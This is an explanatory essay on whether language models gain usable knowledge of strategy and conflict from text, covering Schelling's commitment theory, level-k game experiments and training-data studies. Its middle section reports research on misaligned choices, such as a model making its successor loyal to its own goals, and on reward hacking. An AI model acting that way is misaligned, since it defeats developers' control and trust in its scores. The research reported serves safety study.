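# Do language models learn usable knowledge of strategy and conflict from text?

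## What would count as usable knowledge of strategy?

A language model is a program that learns from a very large collection of text and then produces text. Much of that collection concerns conflict, including game theory textbooks, reports of bargaining experiments, histories of wars, diplomats' memoirs and advice on asking for a raise. Researchers now have these models bargain, compete in simulated markets and command imaginary states, so it matters whether the models learned anything from the text that they can use. The answer depends heavily on what counts as knowledge, since a student can write a good exam answer on bargaining and still overpay for a used car.

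### Games and payoffs

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations, called games, in which each party's result depends on both its own choice and the choices of others. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) used this dependence to distinguish games of strategy from games of skill and games of chance. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one party, and one party can gain without the other losing. Schelling thought that pure conflict rarely occurs outside wars of extermination, and that in most disputes some outcomes are worse for both sides than others. He used "winning" to mean doing well by one's own values rather than beating the adversary.

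In a simple example, one firm, the incumbent, has a market to itself, and a second firm, the entrant, is thinking of entering. If it does, the incumbent can accommodate it and share the market, or fight a price war that hurts both.

| Outcome | Entrant's payoff | Incumbent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 0 | 10 |
| Entrant enters, incumbent accommodates | 3 | 5 |
| Entrant enters, incumbent fights | −2 | 1 |

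The numbers are illustrative, but Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Extensive games*, rank the outcomes in the same order.

Suppose the incumbent announces that it will fight. The way to check the announcement is to start at the end. With the entrant already in the market, fighting pays the incumbent 1 and accommodating pays 5, so it will accommodate. The entrant can work this out too, compares 3 with 0, and comes in. A credible threat is one that the party making it would find worthwhile to carry out if the moment came, and the threat to fight fails that condition. (An incumbent that confused winning with beating its rival would see things differently, since a price war leaves it 3 points ahead of the entrant and accommodation only 2.)

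Nash equilibrium, the best-known solution concept in game theory, does not by itself rule out empty threats. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, traces it to John Nash's 1951 paper and notes that in 1928 John von Neumann had reduced games with many moves to a single stage in which the players choose complete plans simultaneously. Treated this way, the entry game has two equilibria. In one, the entrant comes in and the incumbent accommodates. In the other, the incumbent plans to fight any entrant, and the entrant stays out. Neither party gains by changing its plan alone, because the entrant would fall from 0 to −2 and the incumbent collects 10 whatever it plans to do about an entry that never happens. This second equilibrium rests on the incumbent's empty threat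 to fight. Game theorists therefore also require that a plan make sense at every point in the order of moves, including points that play never reaches. Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, introduces this requirement as perfectness.

### Commitment

The incumbent's problem is that it still has a choice at the end, and one remedy is to give up that choice. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, described the paradox this way: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself." His example is a house worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. The $20,000 is the buyer's reservation value, the worst deal a bargainer would still accept instead of walking away. A seller who knows this value will ignore the buyer's declaration that he won't pay more than $16,000. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third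 party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. His declaration is now true, so the seller must either accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

The incumbent can do the same by depositing a bond of 5 with an outsider, who keeps the money if the incumbent accommodates. Accommodating now pays 5 − 5 = 0 and fighting still pays 1, so the threat to fight is credible. The entrant would get −2 by entering and 0 by staying out, so it stays out, and the incumbent keeps its 10 and its bond. Any bond above 4 would work.

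Commitments like this are harder to carry out than to describe. Schelling pointed out that a commitment wastes flexibility unless the other side can see and understand it. Timing matters too. If two bargainers bind themselves by letters that cross in the post, they end up in incompatible positions from which neither can retreat. Someone may also buy off the third party who holds the bond. In the entry game, once the entrant is in, the bondholder gets 5 if the incumbent accommodates and nothing if the incumbent fights. The bondholder would therefore accept a smaller payment, say 3, in return for letting the incumbent accommodate. That leaves the incumbent with 5 − 3 = 2, which is better than the 1 it gets from fighting. An entrant who foresees that deal will enter anyway. So the bond works only if the holder cannot or will not renegotiate, perhaps because it has a reputation to protect.

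States rarely post bonds, but they commit themselves in other ways, some of which Schelling described in "The Art of Commitment", a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. For example, Chiang Kai-shek moved a large part of his best troops to the island of Quemoy, where evacuation under fire would have been very hard. If the Chinese Communists attacked, the troops would have to fight, and the United States would probably have to help them.

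The incumbent's threat is a case of deterrence, which means using a threat to prevent an act. Using a threat to force an act is what Schelling, for want of a better word, called compellence. Someone making a deterrent threat can then wait. The incumbent posts its bond, does nothing more, and leaves the timing to the entrant. If the entrant had already opened its shops, the incumbent would have to start the price war to drive it out and keep it up, earning 1 instead of 5, until the entrant gave way. A compellent threat also needs a deadline, since otherwise the other side can put off complying forever, and some indication of how much compliance is enough.

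Both kinds of threat also need an assurance. "One more step and I shoot" deters only someone who expects to be safe if they stop. In deterrence, the assurance becomes more credible each day that the target stays put and is not attacked. A party that has just forced one concession finds it much harder to show that it will not demand another.

### What there is to read

Ideas like these appear in very different kinds of writing. Formal theory derives what parties should do, given their payoffs. Reports of laboratory experiments record what people did when researchers had them play such games. Case histories describe what particular governments or firms did, usually with one outcome and many possible causes. Practical advice is written for people who will soon have to negotiate.

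The formal theory above is normative: it sets out how parties should act if they know what they want and calculate accordingly, while a descriptive theory sets out how they do act. Schelling defended the assumption of rational behavior because it helps in building theory, and he thought correct play could serve as a benchmark for studying actual behavior, but he warned that the results might be a caricature. Anyone who mistakes the normative theory for a descriptive one will expect every real entrant to reason backwards from the end of the game.

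*Coercion Theory (2020)*, an introduction for practitioners, reports that military officers who understand deterrence well dislike Schelling's emphasis on threats, and that few want to regard combat deaths as a kind of message. Writing for practitioners also tends to leave out formal reasoning. In the preface to the 1980 edition of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling recalled an editor who made him cut a few two-by-two payoff tables from an article on arms control, for fear they would intimidate readers. Such an article gives the conclusion of a calculation without the calculation. A model trained on the whole literature is therefore exposed to the same idea as a proof, an anecdote, a maxim and something professionals dislike.

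### How a model learns from it

In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. It assigns probabilities to what might follow a passage, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual continuation slightly more probable. The result is called a base model. This procedure does not reward good strategy as such, so when the passage is a transcript of a botched negotiation, the model is trained to predict the negotiators' mistakes.

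Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant or agent, using examples, human preferences between answers, or rewards for completing tasks. The result is called an aligned model. Post-training can change how a model responds to a threat or an offer, so a finding about an aligned model may not hold for its base model, and vice versa.

Many models also write out reasoning before they answer. The written steps become part of the text from which the model generates its next words, so the model can work out that fighting yields a payoff of 1 and accommodating yields 5 before it names a move. To act over many turns, a model also needs surrounding software. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this software the harness. It builds the prompts, calls outside tools, tracks the state of the task and loops through reasoning, acting and observing.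 When an agent forgets an offer it made ten turns ago, the cause may be the harness rather than the model's grasp of bargaining.

### State, predict, act

To find out whether a model has learned the lesson of the entry game, a researcher can ask it to explain why the threat is empty and what the bond would change. This tests declarative knowledge, or knowing that something is so. But textbooks by Rasmusen and by Osborne and Rubinstein include versions of the game, so a model may just recall the answer. Researchers call it contamination when a test's questions or answers appear in the training text. Changing the numbers slightly helps reveal whether the model is relying on recall. If the incumbent's payoff from fighting were 6 instead of 1, the threat would be credible without a bond, and a model that repeated the textbook answer would be wrong.

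Predicting what a real entrant will do is a separate task. If the entrant puts the chance of a price war at p, it expects 3(1 − p) − 2p = 3 − 5p from entering, which beats staying out as long as p is below 0.6. A forecaster therefore has to guess what the entrant believes, and that belief may be mistaken. The incumbent may also have other markets to protect, in which case a ruinous fight in this one can be worthwhile because it makes later threats believable. Schelling made the same point about local resistance to local aggression. The entrant, too, may have options missing from the payoff table. It could use what Schelling discussed as salami tactics, opening one small shop and then another so that the incumbent never has a clear occasion to respond.

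Acting well requires still more. A model playing the incumbent has to recognize without a prompt that its threat is empty and find a way to bind itself. It must choose a large enough bond and a holder who will not renegotiate, and make the arrangement visible before the entrant decides. If the entrant comes in anyway, the model must then fight. This is procedural knowledge, or knowing how to do something. A single move is poor evidence of it, because an incumbent with no bond is right to accommodate after entry, and its mistake, if it made one, came earlier. A good result doesn't prove much on its own either, since a timid entrant would have stayed out whatever the incumbent did.

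A model might pass any one of these tests and fail the others. For example, a model trained on thousands of accounts of how people bargain could forecast their offers fairly well, but make the same offers, errors included, when it bargains itself. Here, knowledge of strategy counts as usable if a model can use it to predict and act successfully in situations that the text did not describe. Stating the principle does not qualify, however well the model does it. Situations can be more or less novel. Changing the payoffs in a textbook example is a smaller departure from the text than creating a setting in which nobody has mentioned threats or commitment. A tournament of simulated nuclear crises comes closer to testing usable knowledge than an essay question on deterrence does.

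### Knowing that and knowing how

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle drew the distinction behind these tests in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), where he separated knowing that from knowing how. In one of his examples, a soldier who endorses the principles of Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, is not a shrewd general unless he can also apply them. Ryle was arguing against the view that acting intelligently means first considering a suitable rule and then carrying it out. He replied that considering a rule is itself something one can do well or badly, because one has to pick the relevant maxim out of thousands and fit it to a case whose details the maxim does not mention. If each of those steps required considering a further rule first, nobody could ever begin.

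Strategic writing makes the difficulty worse because its maxims conflict. Schelling noted that the US Defense Department had come to favor having many options for responding to an enemy. He called this a good principle, but said its opposite was also good because some options are an embarrassment. A model that has learned both principles still has to identify which one applies to its situation.

Ryle's account also implies that skill can exist without theory. People avoided fallacies before Aristotle wrote down the rules of reasoning, and a witty person can make good jokes without being able to explain how. So a model might bargain well even if it explains bargaining badly, and a poor essay on commitment would not show that it cannot commit. Ryle also observed that people can plan shrewdly but perform stupidly, which is close to what language model researchers call the knowing-doing gap.

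Some philosophers, called intellectualists, reject the division and hold that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* reviews their case. Critics describe a learner who watches a swimmer and correctly believes "that is a way in which I could swim", but would still drown. Intellectualists usually reply that the learner knows this fact, but not in the distinctively practical way a swimmer does, a notion many find obscure.

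The psychological evidence is mixed on whether declarative and procedural knowledge are separate. HM, a patient who could not form new memories of facts after brain surgery, improved over ten trials at tracing a star from its reflection in a mirror, which suggests that the brain has a separate system for each. Yet HM could do the task only after someone had reminded him what it was, so the skill may have drawn on both. The three tests don't depend on which side is right, since both accept that a person can be told how to swim and still be unable to do it.

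It is less clear what reading can do for a strategist. It can convey truths. Schelling recalled John Strachey, a Marxist economist and former British defense minister, saying that before he read *The Strategy of Conflict* he had not understood that conflict and common interest could be parts of one structure. But Ryle held, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that procedures, unlike truths, can only be inculcated, and gradually. Pretraining doesn't fit neatly into Ryle's distinction. It is a long series of small corrections, so it is more like drill than like being told something, but most of the drill is in continuing texts about conflict, and only some of those texts record anyone bargaining. However, an offer or a threat, unlike a swimming stroke, is often itself a piece of text.

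## Can reading about conflict change how a model behaves?

In the transcript of a used-car sale, the seller mentions early on that a dealer has offered $7,500. Some pages later the buyer offers $7,000, and a model in pretraining has to predict the seller's answer. If the model has learned only how such conversations usually sound, it might give a refusal a probability of 0.5. If it compares the buyer's offer with the dealer's, it can raise that to 0.9. The training error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual text, so when the seller refuses, the error is 0.11 instead of 0.69. Over many passages like this one, the training algorithm strengthens whatever internal calculation tracks what people want and what they will settle for.

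Predicting a textbook trains a different ability. A model can complete the sentence "a threat is credible if the party making it would" from similar sentences in other textbooks, without working out what anyone wants. Worked exercises fall in between, because a model must either do the subtraction or have memorized the answer to predict the number after "accommodating now pays 5 − 5 =".

A model that can predict the seller's responses still needs a way to choose its own offers. It can imitate a buyer by writing what a buyer would probably say next, and a prompt that describes a shrewd buyer may produce better offers than one that describes a careless buyer. It can also search by writing out several possible offers, predicting the seller's answer to each, and then choosing the offer with the best predicted result, a step that pretraining never requires.

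A language model can also predict moves in some texts without understanding the parties, because historians write knowing how the conflict ended. An ultimatum in a chapter called "The Road to War" will probably fail, and a model can learn that without knowing what the government that received it wanted.

### Can text supply practice?

The psychologist John Anderson proposed in 1983 that people acquire a skill by first learning facts and then, through practice, turning them into rules of the form "if this condition holds, do that". Chen and Qu (2026) apply his theory to language models in *InvestPhilBench*. They argue that text conveys the facts, but that turning them into rules takes active application, which training on text alone cannot provide.

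Chen and Qu's evidence comes from a test on the methods of well-known investors. In their reconstruction, Warren Buffett's checklist has six steps, and the analysis ends if a company fails any of them. A pharmaceutical company fails the first step because Buffett considers that industry outside his competence, so a model that goes on to discuss the company's price has misapplied the checklist, even if the discussion is sensible. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.93 out of 1 on an overall measure of how well it reconstructed such procedures, but that measure rewarded fluent prose. When Chen and Qu scored the individual steps, the strongest models got about 0.77, and only 0.57 to 0.62 when they had to apply the steps to a new case.

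The results fit the theory but are weak evidence for it. Chen and Qu call their comparison preliminary. It covers only four models, different judges graded the answers, and no people have taken the test, so nobody knows how someone who had only read Buffett would do. In an earlier pilot, scores were 16 percentage points lower on questions about procedures than on questions about facts, but Chen and Qu now regard that gap as an artifact of the pilot.

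Text that records a procedure step by step can also supply something very like practice. In *Stability Does Not Mirror Plasticity*, Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a tiny network of the type used in language models on 256,000 written traces of breadth-first search, a method of exploring a web of linked points by visiting the nearest ones first. The network wrote out the entire search correctly 93% of the time on webs it had never seen. It had also memorized a large set of random sequences. Search and recall relied mainly on different components, though recall needed both. After the researchers trained the network on new random sequences, it no longer completed a single search without error.

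So the claim that text cannot teach procedures is too strong, but strategists seldom write traces of this kind. A general's memoir gives the order, its result, and perhaps one alternative, but rarely the many others the general considered and rejected.

### Messages and moves

Another objection concerns how people judge a model's output. In *Experts Have World Models. LLMs Have Word Models*, a 2026 guest essay for the newsletter *Latent Space*, Ankit Maloo imagines a new employee who needs Priya, an overworked designer, to review some drafts. A chatbot writes her a polite message telling her there is no rush, and a friend who works in finance thinks it is perfect. A colleague who knows Priya says that she sorts requests by urgency and will put this one at the bottom. The colleague suggests asking for 15 minutes before Friday and naming the problem that is holding up the work.

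The friend judged the message as text, while the colleague treated it as a move that Priya would answer. Ankit Maloo argues that post-training pushes models toward the friend's standard because human raters score each reply by itself and favor politeness and balance. Trial lawyers and negotiators learn from opponents who exploit their mistakes. Maloo adds that a model merely prompted to negotiate aggressively will do so consistently, so an opponent can probe it, find the pattern and use it.

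The essay argues from an invented example, and its argument applies better to post-training than to pretraining. Transcripts contain replies as well as messages, so learning to predict them rewards a model for anticipating how people will react to a message. In a written negotiation, the opponent's probes are part of the text the model reads, which weakens the essay's claim that a model cannot notice when an opponent is testing it. Experiments are needed to show whether the model uses those probes well.

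The example shows a gap in the written record, though. If Priya ignores the polite message, she writes nothing, so no document connects the words "no rush" with the delay that followed. Ankit Maloo writes that "text is the residue of action" and gives the case of an investor who publishes an article with an opinion about a company. The article leaves out how much money the investor has staked, how they timed its publication to avoid giving away a plan, and what they would do if the opinion proved wrong.

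Conflict produces many such gaps. Bargainers hide their reservation values, and those who later disclose them in memoirs have reputations to protect. A bluff that nobody calls looks the same in the written record as a credible threat, and people whose bluffs failed have little reason to write about them.

Successful deterrence is documented even less well, because nothing happens when it works. Suppose the incumbent posts a bond in 100 markets like the one in the entry game, and 90 entrants stay away while 10 enter, leading to price wars. If business historians write about every price war but only one in ten of the markets where no one entered, readers will find 10 failures and 9 successes. Deterrence will appear to have failed more than half the time, even though it worked in 90% of the markets. These numbers are invented, but any preference for dramatic cases would skew the record in the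 same direction. A model that learned frequencies from these accounts would badly underestimate how well bonds work, unless it had also learned the theory and could use it to correct the examples.

### Training on descriptions

Researchers can test whether a description changes a model's behavior by training the model on it and then leaving the description out of the prompt. The model has to use information from training that isn't in the prompt, an ability researchers call out-of-context reasoning.

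In *Programming by Backprop*, Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on the code of 200 short, randomly generated Python programs that turn one whole number into another. The training text also included 30 worked examples for each of 100 programs, but none for the other 100. The researchers then tested the model on the programs it had seen only as code, asking it to apply each one to a number without showing it the code again.

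Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, answered 37% of these questions correctly when it trained first on the programs with examples and then on the code of the others. Without the first stage, training on the code improved its answers little or not at all. After the first stage, the code of a single program could replace up to 100 worked examples of it. The model had to learn how code in general relates to behavior before a new piece of code could change what it did.

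The textbook corresponds to the training objective that lowers −log p(s | c), where s is the code and c is a pointer to it, such as the program's name. The transcript corresponds to the objective that lowers −log p(y | c, x), where x is the input and y the correct result. Pretraining text on strategy contains both theory and recorded play, so a large model may already have learned something about how they relate, though this is a conjecture. The experiment also had limits. The researchers had to present each program in varied wordings for the method to work. Models learned better from code than from English descriptions, although the difference was smaller in larger models, and they were still less reliable than when the code was in the prompt.

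Cook and colleagues also trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on new ciphers that shift letters along the alphabet. When the worked examples favored a few particular shifts, as examples on the web do, the model did worse on the others. Training on the cipher's code made its performance more consistent across shifts, and combining code with skewed examples worked best. Training on deterrence theory could in principle correct for a skewed history of crises in the same way. However, a cipher has one right answer and no opponent, and maxims about threats are much vaguer than code.

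*Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) tested something closer to ordinary conduct. The researchers trained GPT-4o on 300 questions and answers describing three fictitious chatbots: Pangolin replies in German, Albatross gives wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training text contained no sample dialogue from any of them. The researchers then showed the model a conversation in which its own earlier replies were in German and asked for its name. It answered "Pangolin" at least 84% of the time, compared with 49% when it had seen no replies. It failed to name the other two chatbots from their behavior, and the smaller GPT-4o mini failed with all three.

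In a second experiment, they trained GPT-4o over seven rounds on replies with an increasing share of words beginning with vowels. A model that had read the descriptions began half its words with vowels after four rounds, while a model that had not read them took all seven. Again, GPT-4o mini showed no significant difference. This is weak evidence because it concerns one odd habit in one model. Still, it fits Anderson's own account, in which facts come first and make practice more productive, better than it fits the conclusion that a model learns only facts from text.

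### Changing what a model has read

Both experiments added descriptions to a finished model. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) instead changed the pretraining text, to test whether writing about badly behaved AI makes models behave badly. The study compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. One model learned from ordinary web text. Another learned from text with most discussion of AI filtered out, which meant replacing about 9% of the pretraining documents. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus millions of synthetic documents, about 1% of the total. AI systems behaved badly in one model's synthetic documents and well in the other's.

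The researchers then presented scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, meaning contrary to what the developers intended. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the official specification or to the model's own goals. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in some of the scenarios but not the others.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, questions that the documents covered | Misaligned choices, other questions |
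|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then received the same post-training. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The effect of the documents about bad behavior did not last through post-training, after which the model trained on them made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text.

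This is good evidence that text on one theme can change what a model chooses. But the model was choosing between two actions that the researchers had written out, and picking the better-behaved one takes no skill against an opponent. Training on war histories might similarly make a model more willing to use force without making it better at judging when force works.

Training on added documents does not always change even a model's disposition. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes adding about 56,000 synthetic documents to the training of Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The documents presented reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the scoring of a task, as compatible with good behavior on the grounds that it helps developers find flaws. They did not prevent the broader misbehavior that can appear once a model has learned to reward hack. The experiment used about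 200 million tokens (words or fragments of words) late in training, whereas Tice and colleagues used more than 5 billion in each model to which they added documents. The two studies also examined different behaviors, so comparing them doesn't show how much text is enough.

### Which texts were responsible?

Existing models have read nearly everything, and if one of them bargains well, the skill might come from Schelling, from novels or from thousands of online sales. Data attribution tries to estimate how much each training document contributed to an output. The exact method would be to remove one document, train the model again and compare, which is far too expensive to repeat for millions of documents. Researchers therefore use an approximation called an influence function:

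influence of x on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, L(x, θ) for its error on document x, and f for a measure of the output being studied, such as the error on a particular answer. The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which the document pushes the parameters. H is a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the total training error curves around the current parameters. The inverse of H converts the push into an estimated shift in the parameters, and the gradient ∇f converts that shift into an estimated change in f. H is too large to use directly for a language model, so researchers have to approximate it too.

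Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied the method to two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and 5 million of their pretraining documents. The 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger, but almost never contained the answer to a simple mathematical problem. The documents that influenced the mathematical answers often showed how to solve problems of the same type, in formulas or code, and a document that influenced one problem tended to influence others that required the same procedure. If strategy works like this, a worked solution to an entry game would teach a model more than a definition of a credible threat. But the mathematical problems covered only two-step arithmetic, slopes and linear equations.

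The attribution study closest to strategy is about everyday social judgment. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, sorted 5.7 million documents from the training text of OLMo3-7B, an open model, into 576 groups by topic and format. They estimated how much each group helped the model on SocialIQA, a multiple-choice test about ordinary social situations, and on three other tests. The groups' estimated effects on SocialIQA were almost uncorrelated with their effects on a test of social science knowledge (a correlation of 0.06). The group that helped most on SocialIQA combined the topic of literature with the format of customer support, and conversational text was prominent among the leading groups.

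Matlin and colleagues then checked the estimates by unlearning, which is further training meant to suppress the effect of chosen documents. Unlearning the high-influence groups of documents reduced accuracy on SocialIQA by 1.6 percentage points more than unlearning random documents on the same topics. On the test of social science knowledge, the difference was 0.17 points, too small to distinguish from zero. A later version of the paper reports the same selective damage in two other open models, although which groups helped varied with the training text. These results make it risky to assume that a model's social skills come from social science texts, though SocialIQA tests everyday social judgment rather than bargaining.

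Attribution has limits that more computing power won't remove. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out that the scores of individual documents don't add up to the effect of a group, and that a readable label such as "dialogue" is only a hypothesis about why a group matters. They describe how Coalson and colleagues tried to make a model less toxic by deleting the highest-scoring documents. Deleting a tenth of the documents reduced toxicity by 10% at most, and deleting half reduced it by a third but damaged the model's general language ability.

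Unlearning is also an imperfect check, because suppressed behavior can return after training on unrelated facts. *Position* (2026), a critique of how researchers use the term "unlearning", adds that a document's influence can persist as a general skill even when the model no longer reproduces anything from it. For example, a model that had "unlearned" Schelling might be unable to define a credible threat but still post a bond to make its own threat credible.

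### Models that stop at a date

A more drastic way to remove a literature is to train a model only on text from before anyone wrote it. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), a paper on using such models to study the human mind, warns that telling a modern model to ignore later knowledge does not reliably remove it. *Introducing talkie* describes a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on English text from before 1931. Its makers showed it a few Python programs and asked it to write new ones, which it cannot have memorized. It wrote some correct programs but did far worse than models trained on web text.

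A corpus of that age can include Clausewitz and diplomats' memoirs, but nothing by Nash or Schelling. If talkie, playing the incumbent, proposed posting a bond, that would show that the idea doesn't require the modern theory of commitment. Failure would be harder to interpret. The release page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, includes a modern twin with the same architecture and training compute, but the twin was also trained on nearly a century of other writing, so any advantage it had might come from Schelling, computer code, or the quantity of argument recorded online.

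It is also difficult to keep models of this kind free of modern ideas and to make them capable. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes taking even the answers used in post-training from old documents, because a modern model's help would introduce modern ideas. To check for leaks, the developers measured the probability the model assigned to descriptions of events. This probability fell for events after the cutoff, while a modern model's stayed fairly flat. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025), which covers models for finance, names computing power and the shortage of old text as the main obstacles. A low score on a strategy test might therefore reflect a model's general weakness.

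### Twin models

The decisive experiment would train two models with the same architecture, amount of compute and text in the same order, except that one corpus would have comparable writing on other subjects in place of the strategy literature. After identical post-training, both models would take the three tests of stating, predicting and acting, using games generated after the text was collected. If they differed only in how well they explained credible threats, the model trained on the literature would have learned only to recite it. If that model also found ways to commit itself in unfamiliar games, and the other did not, it would have gained usable knowledge from the literature. If the two played equally well, their skill would have come from elsewhere, or neither would have any.

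The researchers would need several pairs of training runs, because two runs can differ by chance. They would also have to test general reasoning, since a model that had become worse at arithmetic would misjudge payoffs too. And they would have to decide what counts as strategy literature. Papers on game theory are fairly easy to remove, but the idea of a binding commitment also appears in novels, sports columns and advice for parents. Separate runs could remove the formal theory, the laboratory reports, the case histories and the practical advice one at a time, which would show whether proofs or examples had changed the model's behavior.

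Nobody appears to have published this experiment for the strategy literature. Tice and colleagues came closest in design, but they varied what models read about AI and measured the models' disposition. Each of their runs took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a data-center chip, so training three pairs of matched models at that scale would take about 120,000. A smaller experiment could use less computing time, because they obtained most of the benefit of the documents about well-behaved AI by adding them only in the last tenth of base training. Researchers could likewise take copies of one partly trained model and give strategy texts to half of them. That would measure the effect of more strategy texts on a model that has already been trained on some, but not how a model would play if it had been trained on none.

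## Do models understand strategic theory or recall famous examples?

To find out what language models have learned about strategy, researchers mostly give them short written games and study their choices. A model can make a correct choice by working through the payoffs or by relying on memory. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) argues that a model facing a strategic problem retrieves and recombines material from its training text rather than computing a solution from the payoffs. If that is right, models should do well on famous games and badly on games unlike any in their training text.

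### Levels of reasoning

The economists Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein published the 11–20 game in 2012. Two players each ask for a whole-number amount of money from 11 to 20 without seeing the other's request, and each receives what they asked for. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other receives an extra 20.

A level-0 player ignores the opponent and asks for 20, the most anyone can be sure of getting. A level-1 player expects the opponent to ask for 20, so it asks for 19 and hopes to collect 19 + 20 = 39. A level-2 player expects the opponent to ask for 19, so it asks for 18. In level-k theory, each level above 0 gives the best response to the level below it, which in this game means asking for 20 − k.

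A request therefore suggests how many steps of reasoning a player took, but extra steps can reduce the player's earnings. Against a level-0 opponent, asking for 19 earns 39, while asking for 18 earns 18. A player does best by reasoning one level above the opponent, and so has to guess how many steps the opponent will take.

The Nash equilibrium strategy is different. No pair of fixed requests is an equilibrium, because one player could always do better by changing, so in equilibrium players must choose at random with the right probabilities. Asking for 20 always earns 20, so every other request in use must also earn 20 on average. For 19, this means 19 + 20p = 20, where p is the chance that the opponent asks for 20, so p is 0.05. The same calculation for lower requests gives probabilities of 0.10 for 19, 0.15 for 18, 0.20 for 17 and 0.25 for 16. The remaining 0.25 goes to 15, and nobody asks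 for 14, because it would earn only 14 + 20 × 0.25 = 19.

*The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Kader and Lee, 2025) tested six models on this game and two others. Three were reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. For each game, Kader and Lee collected 100 sets of answers from each model tested. They estimated τ (tau), the average number of steps in a variant of level-k theory where players expect a mixture of all the lower levels. People in the original 11–20 experiment averaged 3.14 steps, and no model averaged more than 1.21. A second method, which estimates the share of answers at each level, put Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking about even with people and the other models well behind.

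All six models answered correctly when Kader and Lee told them the opponent's request and asked for the best reply. The models could do the calculation, but most did not repeat it over successive steps of reasoning when they had to predict the request themselves.

The results were better in a guessing game where each player tries to name a given multiple of the other's guess. For example, one player might choose a number between 100 and 900 and aim for half of the other's guess, while the other chooses between 100 and 500 and aims for one and a half times the first player's. OpenAI's o1-preview averaged 2.84 steps of reasoning, compared with 1.78 for people. Economists have written much less about this game than about the most famous guessing games, so recall is a less likely explanation. But GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash failed nearly all the preliminary questions about best replies, and Kader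 and Lee left both models out.

### What a depth score measures

Many earlier studies scored models by how close their play came to equilibrium. This measure can reward a player that doesn't understand the game. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, the equilibrium is to play each side half the time, so a program that ignores the payoffs and flips a coin gets a perfect score.

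Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, estimated depth of reasoning instead. They tested 22 models on games of competition, cooperation, mixed motives and hidden information. Their statistical model assumes that a level-k player chooses action a with a probability proportional to

exp(γ · k · U(a))

where U(a) is the payoff the player expects from the action, given what lower levels do, and γ measures how strongly payoffs affect choices in that particular game. A level-0 player chooses at random, and deeper players make fewer costly errors. Fitting the formula to a model's choices gives its average level τ, separately for each game.

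OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 led in most of the games, but a high score in one game did not guarantee a high score in another. In another version of the study, *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, o1's estimated level is 4.74 in the basic competitive game and 0.14 in the basic mixed-motive game, while DeepSeek-R1's levels are 0.08 and 2.72. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Claude 3 Opus's level in the competitive game from 1.13 to 4.26 but lowered GPT-4o's from 1.54 to 0.51. Jia and colleagues also found that longer reasoning did not consistently produce better decisions.

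Some of these differences may have little to do with depth of reasoning. The mixed-motive games include the prisoner's dilemma, in which a player does better by defecting whatever the other player does. Every player from level 1 upward should defect, so the choice can't distinguish level 1 from level 4. A model that cooperates on principle gets a score near zero, as if it had chosen at random. A Granite model with 3 billion parameters, much smaller than o1, got the highest score in the basic mixed-motive game, 3.90, perhaps only because it defected more consistently.

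*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) addresses this problem by requiring that any game used to measure depth of reasoning lead to a different action at each level. Some bargaining games don't meet this requirement. Suppose a level-0 player claims 6 of 10 items. A level-1 player claims the remaining 4, and a level-2 player, expecting a claim of 4, claims the other 6. An observer who sees a claim of 6 can't tell whether the player is at level 0 or level 2.

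### The trouble with famous games

In the beauty contest, another game that Kader and Lee used, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A level-1 player expects the others to choose at random and average 50, so picks 33. A level-2 player expects the others to pick 33, so picks 22. In the only equilibrium, everyone picks 0. Articles on the game have given these numbers for decades, so a model can recall any of them without doing the reasoning.

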